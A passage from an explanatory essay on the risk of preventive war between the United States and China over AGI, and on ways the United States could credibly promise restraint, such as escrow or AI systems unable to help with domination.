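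Delaney breaks the case for a Chinese attack into claims that can be judged separately. China would have to expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, and it would have to act on that expectation. For an attack, or the threat of one, to achieve its purpose, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war. Even if each of these three steps were 70 percent likely given the ones before, the whole sequence would have only about a one-in-three chance.

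Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to preserve a monopoly more likely than an attack to prevent one, and their variables suggest why. A state that already has AGI knows it works and can judge what it would lose by sharing the advantage. It may also have better weapons and cyber capabilities, which would make an attack easier and more effective. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a stronger opponent, possibly before anyone knows whether AGI will matter as much as that state fears.

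This finding weakens the case for delay, because a leader that has reached AGI and sees a slowed rival about to follow is in the more dangerous of the two situations. Delay might even make that situation more common. If the two countries would otherwise have reached AGI a few weeks apart, the leader would have had almost no monopoly to preserve. An export control that stretched the gap to 18 months would give the leader time to get used to its advantage and plan how to keep it. It would also give the leader time to negotiate, and the low overall estimate of war suggests that most leaders would choose to negotiate.

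### Whether a promise of restraint can help

The slowed side would have less reason to attack if it believed the leader wouldn't use its advantage to destroy it. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could credibly promise this. The United States could still have powerful AI, but it would have to convince its adversaries that it would never use that AI to threaten their survival.

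One obstacle is that a penalty that looks large today may look small to a country that has gained enormous power. Another is that intentions change. An adversary may trust the current president but not the next one, or may expect power itself to make American leaders more ambitious. The paper considers several ways around these obstacles.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stake its reputation | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant country may no longer care what others think |
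| Pay a cost now or later, whatever happens | Spending heavily on a gesture of goodwill | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid being attacked |
| Pay a cost that it recovers by keeping its word | Placing assets in escrow and losing them if it breaks the promise | The assets may be worth less than domination |
| Remove its own ability to dominate | AI systems that can't or won't help with it | Nobody can yet build such systems reliably or verify them |

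The LessWrong post on AI and war relies on other countries ostracising a state that breaks a treaty. That can work in ordinary disputes, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need other countries' trade or approval. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. A state could also make sacrifices to show that it is peaceful, but one that secretly plans to dominate has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful one does, so it will make the same sacrifices.

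Escrow is more promising because the United States would lose the assets it had deposited if it broke its word. But governments have hardly any experience with such arrangements, and the deposit would have to be vast. If rapid growth made the United States many times richer, even a deposit that had once seemed enormous might not restrain it.

The United States could reassure an adversary most convincingly by removing its own ability to dominate. A developer could write respect for sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave, but users can still get today's models to do things their developers have forbidden. Designers have also proposed hardware that would keep AI systems from acquiring certain dangerous capabilities, but *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that it could take several years to develop. An adversary would also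 have to be sure that the United States had no secret data centres training other models, and that permitted research would not produce weapons.

The restriction would have to survive in every later generation of AI, including systems that AI helped to design. That conflicts with the common safety aim of letting people correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A government that made it impossible to turn its AI against China might also be unable to fix other flaws in it.

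No single method would reassure a government that was certain of American dominance and hostility, but real governments are much less certain and so easier to reassure. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it to destroy their government. Together, these imply a 12.5 percent chance of that outcome. If American assurances halve the last figure, the combined chance falls to about 6 percent, which might be enough to make waiting better than war.

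Diplomacy can help even though assurances are easy to give. Regular meetings let the United States renew its assurances as leaders change, and they may reveal whether the other side is thinking about an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a promise not to attack AI projects. This would be easier to test than a promise about how superintelligence will be used, because at least some violations would be visible at once.

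If the United States were tempted to attack because it feared that its lead was running out, China would have to offer the assurances, since American restraint would not reduce that temptation. China would face the same obstacles, but it might have more success if it offered the assurances before it caught up, while it still had something to fear from breaking them.

An adversary that expects to catch up in three years needs to believe in American restraint only until then. Reassurance therefore becomes harder the longer the United States aims to stay ahead. China might tolerate a temporary American lead if it trusted the United States for a few years, but to tolerate a campaign to keep it behind permanently, it would have to trust every future American government.
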